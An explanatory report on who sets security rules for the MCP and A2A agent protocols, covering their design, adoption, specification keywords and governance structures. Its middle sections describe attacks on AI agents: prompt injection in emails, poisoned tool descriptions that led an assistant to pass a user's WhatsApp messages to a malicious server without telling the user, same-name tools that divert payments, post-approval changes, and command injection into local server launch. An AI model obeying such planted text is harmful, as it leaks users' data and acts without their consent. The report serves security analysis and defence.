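# Who should set the security rules for open AI agent protocols?

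## What are open agent protocols, and where can a security rule be imposed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files or sending a message. To act on anything outside itself, the agent has to exchange messages with other software. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for those messages. Two of the best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 to let agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both are open, meaning that anyone may read the rules and build software that follows them without asking permission. Both are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation.

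An agent that can read a mailbox or pay an invoice through such a protocol can also do harm through it, so someone has to decide what precautions the software at each end takes. Several parties could make that decision.

### Why developers want one format

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to use 100 tools. If each pairing needs its own connector, developers have to write 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would take 100 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more implementation with it. The reduction is larger for agents that talk to each other, because n agents form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Connecting 50 agents would take 1,225 separate connectors, or 50 implementations of a common protocol.

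According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and finance found that their agents could not hand work to one another without code written for each pairing, and that each new supplier required new code.

Adding a better login check would likewise mean changing 1,000 connectors without a shared protocol, but at most 110 implementations with one. A mistake in the protocol's rules would spread to those implementations just as easily.

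### How MCP and A2A work

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. It also says that servers should be "extremely easy to build", so the host handles the harder jobs, including permissions, user consent and security policy. Even a weekend project can become an MCP server, so much of the protection depends on the makers of hosts.

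Each tool has a short record with its name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses the description to work out when the tool would help. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with one required input, a city name or zip code.

A2A treats the other agent as a closed box, so the calling agent never gets its tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Instead, the calling agent gets an agent card, a file at a fixed address on the other agent's domain that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The calling agent then sends a message. The receiving agent normally opens a task with its own identifier and reports the task's state: submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, or paused until somebody supplies more input or a fresh authorisation.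 A2A and MCP often work together, since an agent that accepts a task through A2A may call MCP servers to complete it.

### How widely they are used

When Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF in December 2025, Model Context Protocol reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its SDKs (software development kits, the shared code that most developers use to implement the protocol) and 10,000 active servers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could already connect to those servers. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million. The protocol's own announcement that day (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gave "close to half-a-billion" for the main SDKs. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of growth than of how many people use MCP.

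The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Such support is an endorsement and is weak evidence of traffic. By November 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* listed 1,289 individual contributors from 262 organisations. The foundation also reports real deployments, with Huawei using A2A between its phone assistant and the apps on HarmonyOS, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supporting it in their clouds.

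### One request, from mailbox to answer

An office worker asks an assistant whether the landlord has replied about the lease. With made-up tool names, the exchange over MCP runs like this:

1. Some days earlier, the worker connected the assistant to an MCP server for the mail account. A browser page opened, the worker approved read access, and the client received a token, a string of characters that proves the approval.
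2. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`. The server returns two tools, `search_mail` and `read_message`. A server may fit this list to the permission behind the token, so a worker who approved only reading need never be offered a `send_mail` tool.
3. The host gives the model the question and the tool descriptions. The model selects `search_mail` with the words "landlord lease".
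4. The host shows this call to the worker for approval, or lets it through.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the search words.
6. The server checks the token, searches the account and returns the matching entries as text.
7. The host adds that text to what the model has in front of it. The model asks for `read_message` on the right email, steps 4 to 6 repeat, and the model writes its answer.

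The server has handled a search phrase and a message number, and everything else stayed with the host. MCP also does not govern what happens inside step 7, because the Model Context Protocol documentation lets each application decide how to use its model and manage the context it receives. Under that division, it is up to the host whether the assistant treats a sentence in the landlord's email as information or as an order.

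Step 1 assumes a person with a browser, and agents increasingly work without one. In its August roadmap Model Context Protocol describes callers that run as cloud programs on behalf of an absent user, or that pass narrower authority to sub-agents. The maintainers are still working out how a server should recognise such callers; their roadmap of 16 November, from Model Context Protocol (2026), sets the next specification release for 30 March 2027. A2A has a related gap. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking when the data company Eon moved three of its agents behind it. Had the office assistant delegated the search to a second agent, that agent might not have known whose mailbox it was entitled to open. (Schifter would still choose A2A again.)

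### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY demand

The obvious place for a security rule is the specification, the document that sets out what an implementation of the protocol has to do. MCP's maintainers write its requirements with keywords from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer may leave undone for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. For example, an MCP client MUST treat a server's claims about how a tool behaves as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and it SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A server's list of tools MAY change over time.

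Words such as MUST and SHOULD have their special meaning only in capitals, according to the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification. The same overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so this is not a formal requirement. The nearest formal rule, on the tools page, is that there SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a tool call. A company with a reason it finds good enough could therefore ship an assistant that reads and sends mail without ever asking the user, and still claim to follow the specification.

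One precaution can also place different requirements on different parties. When a user logs in, the client receives a code from an authorization server, the system that grants access, and an attacker may try to make the client send that code to the wrong place. A field naming the issuer of the code guards against this. In Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), authorization servers SHOULD include the field, while clients MUST check it if it is present. If the server omits it, the client has nothing to check, and both still conform. The maintainers plan to close this gap, and warned in their post on the release candidate that a later version will expect clients to reject responses without the field (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July 2026 version already turned another recommendation into a requirement, that servers send prompts to a user only while handling a request from that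 user's client.

A developer can publish a server that breaks every rule in the specification, including those marked MUST, and the maintainers have no power to take it down. Any enforcement comes mostly from the software at the other end of the connection. Since July 2026, a request to a remote server has had to name its operation in both a header and the body. A server rejects the request if the two disagree, so a careless client stops working and its developer notices. By contrast, a client cannot see whether a server has followed the rule that servers MUST validate all tool inputs, and a server that skips the check works normally until somebody attacks it. Many of the security rules can be broken in this way without the other side noticing. The maintainers concede in the Model Context Protocol overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

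### Seven places for a rule

If a protocol's text cannot enforce its own rules, they must be enforced by someone who controls something developers or users want. The mailbox request depends on several such people, and most of them made their decisions before the worker typed anything. The rules in the table are examples.

| Where the rule applies | Who controls it | A possible rule for the mailbox case |
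|---|---|---|
| Specification | The protocol's maintainers | Clients MUST ask the user before a tool sends mail |
| SDK default | The authors of the shared code | The login check is on unless a developer switches it off |
| Registry admission | The operator of an open catalogue of servers | Only the mail company may publish under its own name |
| Directory review | A company that lists servers inside its AI product | A reviewer tests the server before users can find it |
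| Host application | The maker of the assistant | The assistant shows each outgoing message for approval |
| Deploying organisation | The worker's employer | Staff may connect this server with read access only |
| Law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The supplier has to report a breach within a set time |

SDK defaults probably have more influence than their name suggests, because few developers write a protocol implementation from the specification. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap, the maintainers observe that many developers now point an AI agent at the SDK and let it write the code. Thousands of servers then do whatever the SDK does by default. Ghumare gives an example from A2A. Under version 0.3, the SDK's server code accepted messages that an agent sent in an order the protocol did not allow. In version 1.0, the same mistake raises an error at runtime. MCP's maintainers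 tie their SDKs to the specification through conformance tests, which check whether an implementation does what the specification requires. A change on the specification's main track cannot become final until the project has a conformance test for it, and the project scores its official SDKs on those tests. The Ruby SDK passes them all, according to Model Context Protocol. A perfect score does not guarantee that a server built with the SDK will conform, or that a server running last year's version will.

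Registries and directories both control how users find servers. A registry accepts anyone who meets basic conditions, while a directory lists only the servers a company has chosen. Anthropic's directory for its Claude assistant had more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, compared with 10,000 active servers overall the previous December. The two counts differ in date and method, but they suggest that a company's review covers a small share of the available servers. It may cover a much larger share of use, since millions of people open the directory's connectors every day. Neither a registry nor a directory controls a server that a user installs from elsewhere.

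Every call passes through the host, so the host can stop a single outgoing email. Among the other parties in the table, only an employer that routes the traffic through its own systems is also present at every call. An employer usually has broader but less precise control. Under an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an administrator approves a server once for the whole organisation, and staff get access according to their groups. By withholding approval, the administrator can keep a server away from thousands of people, provided they have no other way to connect to it. Only the law can compel a developer who wants nothing from the other parties in the table.

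### Governing a protocol and governing agents

People in this field use the word "governance" for two different activities. The first is controlling which tools agents may call, under whose account, and with what record of the result. A Microsoft vice president used the word this way in the July release announcement, praising Model Context Protocol (MCP) for helping the company's Foundry product with "centralizing governance, identity, and observability". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) also uses it this way when it proposes a "governance control plane", an architecture that decides what AI systems may do, enforces the decision and records it. The second activity is managing the specification itself. MCP's governance document covers who may propose a change to the specification, who votes on it and who can veto it.

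When maintainers decide whether every MCP client has to ask before sending mail, they are governing the protocol. The question of who should set the security rules is about decisions like this, and about who else could enforce them. An employer that bars its assistants from sending mail is governing agents, though it may well use MCP to do it.

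## Which security failures can protocol rules prevent?

If every developer obeyed every MUST in MCP and A2A, some attacks would stop and others would continue largely unchanged, depending on whether software can perform the checks the rules require. Programs can check whether a request carries a valid token or whether a tool's description has changed since yesterday, and they would all reach the same answer. But no fixed check can determine whether a paragraph in an email will mislead a language model, because that depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the conversation.

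### Logins, permissions and tool names

A mail server without a login would give the office worker's messages to anyone who connected to it. If the worker's token allows sending as well as reading, a thief who copies it can also send mail until the token expires. A specification can require a login, narrow permissions and an expiry date, but MCP leaves authorisation optional. A login can also fail if its details are wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which a malicious client gains access through a go-between server without the user's proper consent.

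Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, looked for gaps of this kind in MCP, A2A and two less familiar protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). In Agora, agents agree on a message format by exchanging documents that describe it. ANP gives each agent an identifier that the agent can cryptographically prove is its own. The researchers picked twelve weaknesses that can arise while people set up, run or update an agent system. They rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two ratings. A weakness of medium likelihood and high impact gets 2 × 3 = 6, which they class as high risk.

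MCP and Agora were rated worst. MCP does not require tools or updates to be signed, or old tokens to be cancelled after an update. A2A was rated in the middle because it relies on OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account with another without sharing a password. But A2A does not strictly limit how long tokens for sensitive operations last. ANP was rated best on identity, and none of the four protocols was rated low throughout.

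The researchers based these ratings on their reading of the specifications, not on incident data, and parts of that reading are open to dispute. For example, they write that MCP agents share their whole context with tools, but MCP's architecture document says a server should get only what it needs. Their list of twelve weaknesses also leaves out prompt injection, because they chose only weaknesses that follow directly from a protocol's design. It leaves out missing logs too, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) includes insufficient logging and auditability among its twelve categories. Both lists cover integrity checks, limits on resource use and the software supply chain.

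Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of their twelve weaknesses by experiment. Their test assistant had to authorise a payment through a bank-approved provider, and it was connected to two MCP servers, one genuine and one hostile, that offered a tool with the same name. The researchers then varied how the client chose between them:

| How the client chose | Payments sent to the hostile server |
|---|---|
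| First match, genuine server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First match, hostile server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, hostile server's text adds signs of trustworthiness | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, hostile server copies the genuine text, tie broken at random | 52 of 100 |

The first three results follow automatically from the client's method, so one trial would have been as informative as 100, and 52 is about what tossing a coin would give. The client was also a small program written for the test. The experiment does show that an MCP client can choose in any of these ways, because the protocol has no standard means of tying a tool's identity to its provider.

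A rule could fix much of this. The host runs a separate client for each server, so it always knows which server offered which tool. The specification could require the host to keep each tool tied to its server and to stay with the provider the user picked. Anbiaee and colleagues would also have a cryptographic signature confirm the provider's identity. The Model Context Protocol project lists signed statements of a server's identity among the topics of its Security Interest Group, the forum that sorts security proposals.

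### What the NSA found in MCP

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which advises organisations adopting MCP. The document says that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed, and it sets out eight concerns. The last column of the table, which assesses what a protocol rule could do, is not the NSA's.

| Concern | What the NSA found left to implementers | Could a protocol rule close the gap? |
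|---|---|---|
| Access control | Whether to tie a session to an identity, require a login, or separate reading data from changing it | Mostly |
| Unsafe handling of structured data | Whether to check the data before using it | Partly: a check catches malformed data but passes a harmful sentence in a valid field |
| Approval | Whether to record approvals and ask again after a change | Yes, for changes that the client can see |
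| Tokens and sessions | Expiry, renewal, cancellation, and protection against repeated messages | Yes |
| Misconfiguration | Whether to keep tasks and data apart | Only a little: it depends on how each organisation uses the server |
| Inconsistent behaviour | How an agent interprets the context it receives | Only a little: much of the variation comes from the model |
| Audit logs | What to record, beyond basic guidance | Yes, for a minimum record |
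| Denial of service | Limits on the number and size of requests | Partly: heavy legitimate work can look like an attack |

The agency illustrates misconfiguration with a server that reports the weather for a location. A developer deploys it without restrictions, which seems harmless, and someone later reuses it to look up information about the people or property at that location. Every message may still have the correct form. For logging, a specification could list what each entry must contain, but a client cannot see whether a remote server keeps a log at all, so enforcing the rule would require an auditor or a customer's contract.

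The NSA makes nine recommendations. It advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, keep sensitive and public data in separate zones, check every parameter, and run each tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Messages should carry signatures and expiry times. Organisations should treat every tool's output as untrusted and log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. They should also track and patch known flaws, and scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers.

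All nine recommendations are tasks for organisations and developers, although the agency writes elsewhere in the paper that fixing the problems requires rework, starting with the protocol's design. An organisation can act on most of the recommendations alone, but signing messages achieves little if the receiving program never checks the signatures. The recommendation on signatures would therefore gain most from becoming a protocol rule.

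The paper predates the July 2026 specification and cites the November 2025 version. One of its complaints was that MCP servers often query the clients connected to them, reversing the usual pattern. The July version narrowed this practice by limiting when a server may prompt a user. But Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July release overall shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers, and opens routes of attack that network security tools cannot detect.

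### Text that the model obeys

A language model receives the user's question, the tool descriptions and any retrieved documents as one run of text. Prompt injection takes advantage of this by placing text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model treats it as an instruction. A poisoned tool description works the same way, but its text reaches the model before anyone has used the tool.

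MCP requires clients to distrust what an untrusted server claims about its tools, but this rule does not prevent attacks through poisoned tool descriptions. The model has to read a description to choose a tool, and reading it exposes the model to the attack. Signatures do not prevent these attacks either, because an attacker can sign a poisoned description. A signature shows only who wrote the description and that nobody has altered it since.

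The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted third-party server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server had no access to the messages, but its tool description led the assistant to fetch them through the trusted server and hand them over without notifying the user. A login check on either connection would not have prevented this, because the assistant was authorized to use both.

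Rules can limit the damage such an attack does. In another of the NSA's cases, users gave an assistant access to all their repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting service. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private files into a public repository. If the assistant had been given access to only one public repository, it could still have been misled, but it could not have reached the private files. Asking the user before anything leaves the account also limits the damage, provided the user reads the request. Filtering tool outputs for suspicious text is less dependable, and the NSA advises caution with security proxies that inspect MCP traffic because they are still early in development.

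### The dispute over launching local servers

An MCP server can run on a remote machine or on the user's own computer. To start a local server, the host runs a command from a configuration entry. It then exchanges messages with the new program over standard input and output, a transport that MCP calls stdio. The host runs whatever command the entry contains before the client can check whether the program is an MCP server.

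Four researchers at OX Security spent the six months to April 2026 studying the consequences and filed more than 30 reports with the makers of affected software, according to Dumbris (2026), in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* The danger arises when someone other than the computer's owner can influence the configuration. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes web applications that let visitors add an MCP server and specify the command that launches it, in some cases without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text in a web page could alter the editor's MCP configuration, and the new command then ran without a click from the user.

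OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* measures the scale of the problem in downloads and servers. The downloads are copies of shared code, many of them in applications that don't give strangers access to the configuration, and the 200,000 servers are an upper estimate. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' tests, in which they ran commands on six live platforms, and from their reports, which led to at least ten entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

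OX asked for a change at the source. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four proposals:

1. Manifest-only launch: the SDK would start only what a manifest, a description of the server prepared in advance, specifies, and would no longer accept any command at all.
2. An allowlist that blocks high-risk commands by default.
3. A "dangerous mode" that developers must switch on before they build launch commands from changing input.
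4. Marketplace rules requiring manifests signed by developers whose identity has been verified.

Anthropic declined them all. It called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and said the design "does represent a secure default", according to OX's report as quoted by flyingpenguin. It held developers responsible for checking what goes into the configuration, and later advised them in its security documentation to use local launching with caution. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used toolkits, gave similar answers. Cursor, another code editor, replied that its users must accept a change to the configuration file before it takes effect.

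Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains this position. Anyone who runs a program has already let it execute code, so a malicious local server needs no further flaw to do damage. On this view, the client's configuration is trusted, much like a command the owner types. The security company ARMO adds that other developer tools behave the same way. Jupyter, a data analysis environment, has started programs from configuration files since about 2015, and development containers can run a command on the host machine when a programmer opens a folder. ARMO notes that MCP at least includes an approval step for each server. The comparison fits the Windsurf case less well, because there the configuration change came from a web page the agent had read.

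The fix would also have broken existing servers that depend on local launch, as Dumbris points out. Users start these servers with many different commands, and under manifest-only launch each server would have stopped working until someone wrote a manifest for it and someone else accepted it. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (2026) reports a related objection, that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the problem down a layer. OX's own results support the claim that filtering would move the problem. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, had each restricted launching to a few familiar commands, and the researchers got past both restrictions because some of the permitted commands can run other commands. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers cannot protect themselves, but it is equally strong evidence against one of OX's proposals,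 putting an allowlist in the SDK.

OX has a good argument that a change in the official SDKs would have reached every project that uses them, whereas leaving the work to developers meant persuading more than 200 projects one at a time. LiteLLM fixed its product and Upsonic added a warning, but OX still listed several others only as reported. Delay also makes repairs harder. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) traces how the early internet put off security, and argues that later repairs had to keep old systems working and compete with insecure versions already in wide use. Most of the people arguing here, including OX and flyingpenguin's author, sell or promote security tools, which is a reason to rely more on the test results than on how they describe the problem.

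A rule about MCP messages could not have solved this problem, because the command runs before the first message, when only the SDK and the application are involved. The SDK receives a finished command, which doesn't show whether the computer's owner or a stranger wrote it. That can be determined in the application, so its maker should have the first duty to keep strangers' text out of the launch command. The SDK's developers still have some responsibility. A "dangerous mode" would have interrupted existing applications only until their developers switched it on, and it would have alerted people who had plainly overlooked the risk. Anthropic's reasons for refusing manifest-only launch are strong, but they are much weaker as reasons for refusing a "dangerous mode".

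### Change after approval

The NSA also points out that after a user or administrator approves a server, the server can gain a new capability or reach new data, often without anyone having to approve it again. A harmless service can therefore come to use sensitive resources without review.

*Change after approval* happens when a tool, server or package changes its behaviour after someone has approved it, and keeps working under the old approval. The approver may be a user who clicked "allow", an employer's administrator, or a company that reviewed the server for its directory. Only changes that could have affected the decision count, so correcting a spelling mistake does not.

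Security researchers call the hostile version a "rug pull". Anbiaee and colleagues describe it as a tool that works as expected until others depend on it, and then withdraws a function or adds a harmful one. The broader definition ignores motive because software cannot detect it, and because a server run honestly can later be sold or taken over by an intruder. It excludes a tool that was harmful from the start, which the original review should have caught, and a mail tool that returns an email containing a prompt injection, since that tool is doing what the user approved.

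How hard a change is to detect depends on where it happens. If the office worker's mail server adds a `send_mail` tool, or rewrites the description of `search_mail` to include an instruction to copy results elsewhere, the client receives the new text the next time it requests the list of tools. A rule could require the client to store a fingerprint of the text the worker approved (a short code calculated from that text) and to suspend any tool whose fingerprint no longer matches. This would have exposed one trick in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use. But servers also change their descriptions for good reasons, and a worker who sees a warning every week will probably stop reading the warnings.

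If the server is a package on the worker's own computer, its code can change while the description stays the same. The host can refuse to run any version except the approved one. This blocks hostile updates, but it also delays repairs until someone approves the new version.

A remote server is harder to check. The mail company might start keeping a copy of every message that `read_message` returns. A rule in the specification could forbid this, but neither the client nor the host could detect a violation, because the tool's name, description and answers would stay the same. A read-only token would limit the harm, and an inspection of the company's systems might reveal the copying.

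## Who decides today what MCP and A2A require?

Suppose a developer wants the MCP specification to require every client to suspend a tool whose description has changed since the user approved it. The developer would have to win a vote among eight people, and either of two Anthropic employees could veto the result. For A2A, a committee on which eight companies have one vote each would decide. The AAIF's board controls a budget and decides which projects to admit, but it has no vote on either specification.

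### How the protocols left their makers

MCP started as an internal project at Anthropic. In July 2025 the project announced its first formal governance model, because procedures that suited a small team had stopped working. The model introduced three ranks of maintainer and the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document anyone can use to propose a change. Maintainers in those ranks still make the decisions about MCP, under a structure that is older than the foundation that hosts it.

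Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF on 9 December 2025, the day the foundation was created. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Block, a payments company, also contributed goose, a framework for running agents, that day, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said that MCP was becoming "critical infrastructure for AI" and that the donation would keep it open and neutral.

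The donation made MCP part of LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company. MCP's governance document requires that company's approval for any change to how the project is run. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it for anyone to use.

The move may also have made cooperation between competitors easier. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits it for OpenAI and Anthropic's joint work on MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and chairs the AAIF's board, so this is a friendly account. OpenAI had also supported MCP since March 2025, well before the foundation existed.

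The move did not change who has the final say over the specification. In April 2026 David Soria Parra, a lead maintainer employed by Anthropic, wrote in a Model Context Protocol post that the governance model had held up well through the move. The same post named Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, as the second lead maintainer. Bucknall and colleagues recount that after Anthropic answered OX Security about local servers, the maintainers wrote that answer into MCP's security policy.

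A2A has moved twice. In June 2025 Google handed the specification, the SDKs and the developer tools to the Linux Foundation, which changed who decides, because Google now has one vote among eight. In August 2025 IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. A year later A2A left the Linux Foundation's general portfolio for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported. The AAIF wrote in its announcement that all its agent projects would now have the same kind of governance in the same place. However, the rules for deciding what MCP requires are very different from those for A2A.

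### MCP's ranks and vetoes

Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but their say in the outcome depends on their rank. MCP's contributor ladder defines the ranks, and the governance document sets out some of the powers that come with them.

| Rank | How a person gets there | Powers | How a person can lose the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Contributes in any form | Can propose a SEP | Does not apply |
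| Member | Contributes for two to three months and finds sponsors | Can lead a working group | Three months without contributing |
| Maintainer | Serves six months as a member, finds a sponsor and gets the core maintainers' approval | Runs one area, such as an SDK | Core maintainers can remove them |
| Core maintainer | Wins a majority of core maintainers and the lead maintainers' approval, or gets a direct appointment from the lead maintainers | Votes on SEPs and can overrule maintainers by majority | Lead maintainers can remove them |
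| Lead maintainer | Succeeds a lead maintainer who leaves | Can veto any decision | Resignation or incapacity |

The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. There are six of them, and the two lead maintainers also belong to the group. Members serve as individuals, with no term limit, and no company has a reserved seat.

The ladder's drafters wanted to prevent any organisation from capturing the project, so a new member needs two sponsors from different organisations. But a single core or lead maintainer can sponsor a new member alone, and the requirement does not apply to the ranks that vote on the specification. For those ranks, the drafters only ask core maintainers to consider whether the group represents the breadth of the MCP ecosystem. Bucknall and colleagues found that all eight people in the group now work for companies in the AAIF's top membership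 tier.

MCP's governance document describes the lead maintainer's position with a half-joking open-source term, "benevolent dictator for life". Lead maintainers are appointed for life, and if one of the two leaves, the other picks the successor. The core maintainers choose only if both have left. Core maintainers can declare that a lead maintainer who has not given notice is unable to continue, which would cover a serious illness but hardly a policy disagreement. The project can also revoke roles for misconduct or long absence after "appropriate review processes", but its contributor ladder does not specify who would review a lead maintainer.

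Maintainers below the lead level cannot easily change these arrangements. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) sets out the amendment procedure. Soria Parra wrote and sponsored this SEP, which was created four days before the AAIF was announced. Only a lead maintainer may propose an amendment. After a comment period of at least five days, two-thirds of all core maintainers must approve it, and then LF Projects must approve it too. Soria Parra considered electing new lead maintainers but thought an election would be slow and disruptive at a critical time. Soria Parra also thought that letting any maintainer propose amendments would probably make the governance unstable.

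If the two lead maintainers vote along with the six others, a two-thirds majority is six of eight votes, so they need at least four of the others to pass an amendment. The others can therefore block an amendment, but they cannot propose one, and the lead maintainers can remove them.

### One security rule, from proposal to release

One example of this procedure is the check on who issued a login code, which was added to MCP in July 2026. Lauber (2026) proposed it as SEP-2468, in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, to stop mix-up attacks.

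The attack works only if a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The user logs in at a legitimate server, but the attacker tricks the client into attributing the response, and the login code in it, to the wrong server. Duende Software (2026), which makes identity software, points out that many traditional web applications rely on a single authorization server, so they don't meet the conditions for the attack. Many MCP servers accept several authorization servers, and some may let new ones register dynamically.

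Lauber did not need to invent a defence. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, had already standardised the issuer field in RFC 9207. The client compares the name in that field with the one it recorded when the login began. The proposal then went through these steps:

1. Lauber submitted it on 25 March 2026. A SEP needs a sponsor among the people who run the project, and Paul Carleton, a core maintainer from Anthropic, took it on.
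2. Contributors reviewed the text in public on GitHub.
3. The project accepted it on 5 May, 41 days after submission, according to ClawdBytes (2026).
4. The maintainers merged the wording into the draft specification on 17 May.
5. The rule came into force with the release of 28 July, as one of six authorization changes that Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes.

The process took 125 days, and for 72 of them the finished text was waiting for the release. A faster vote would have gained little, and the timing of releases matters more. If the core maintainers accepted a security rule just after the July release, it would not enter the next planned version until March 2027, although SDK authors could implement it sooner.

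Lauber is neither a core nor a lead maintainer, so someone outside the voting group can get a security requirement adopted. The defence was an existing standard and a core maintainer sponsored it, which probably helped.

People with a less developed idea can take it to the Security Interest Group, which Delimarsky co-leads. According to Model Context Protocol, the group passes sound proposals to whoever is responsible for the relevant part of the protocol. The group cannot adopt a rule itself.

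Lead maintainers have also used the SEP process for security. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) covers links that install a local server in one click. Because attackers could hide a harmful command in such a link, the proposal requires clients to get the user's explicit consent before running an installation command. Delimarsky submitted it in July 2025, nine months before OX Security's report, and the project has since made it final. The maintainers were willing to impose a rule about local launching on client makers, but OX's later request to change the SDK's default failed.

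### A2A gives each company one vote

A steering committee is responsible for all technical oversight of A2A, and it appoints and removes maintainers. Under A2A's March 2026 governance text, which predates the move to the AAIF, the committee's eight seats belong to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints one employee and may replace that person.

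The project aims for consensus, but if the committee has to vote, each seat has one vote. Half of the eight seats make a quorum, and most decisions need only a majority of those present, so three companies could pass a change at a meeting of four. An electronic vote requires a majority of all the seats, which is five.

The committee intends its meetings to be open to the public. It asks people to discuss significant changes on GitHub "with adequate notice and time for comment", but in March it had not yet decided how much time to allow. Under A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, anyone who wants stricter security can publish an extension independently without waiting for the committee, but it would bind only the developers who chose to use it.

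The company seats were meant to be temporary. The committee is to adopt a "steady state" composition, by election or another method, eighteen months after the project's inception, unless it picks a different date. That would be December 2026 if counted from the June 2025 handover. The text leaves the method to the committee, so the eight companies will themselves decide whether to give up their seats.

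### What the AAIF controls

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists dues of $350,000 for platinum members, $200,000 for gold members and between $5,000 and $75,000 for silver members, depending on how many people they employ. Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay somewhat more. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates but cannot vote. The AAIF had 247 members in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The associates who joined that summer included Stanford University, the physics laboratory CERN and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

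Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members together elect one board member. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the same eight have held the places since the launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These eight, about 3% of the members, are therefore entitled to fill eight of the nine board seats and the whole technical committee.

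Bucknall and colleagues compared this with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a toolkit for building AI models.

| Seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: platinum | 1 per member | 1 per member | 1 per member |
| Board: gold | 1 for all | 1 per 5 members, at most 3 | 1 per 3 members |
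| Board: silver | None | 1 per 10 members, at most 3 | 1 per 10 members, at most 3 |
| Board: others | None | Heads of the technical committee and the end-user body, plus 2 elected developers | 1 for associates, 1 for the technical council |
| Technical committee: platinum | 1 per member | No seats by tier | 1 per member |
| Technical committee: gold | None | No seats by tier | 1 per 3 members |
| Technical committee: silver | None | No seats by tier | None |
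| Technical committee: others | None | Board elects 6, end users 2, project maintainers 1, the committee itself 2 | 1 per project on the council |

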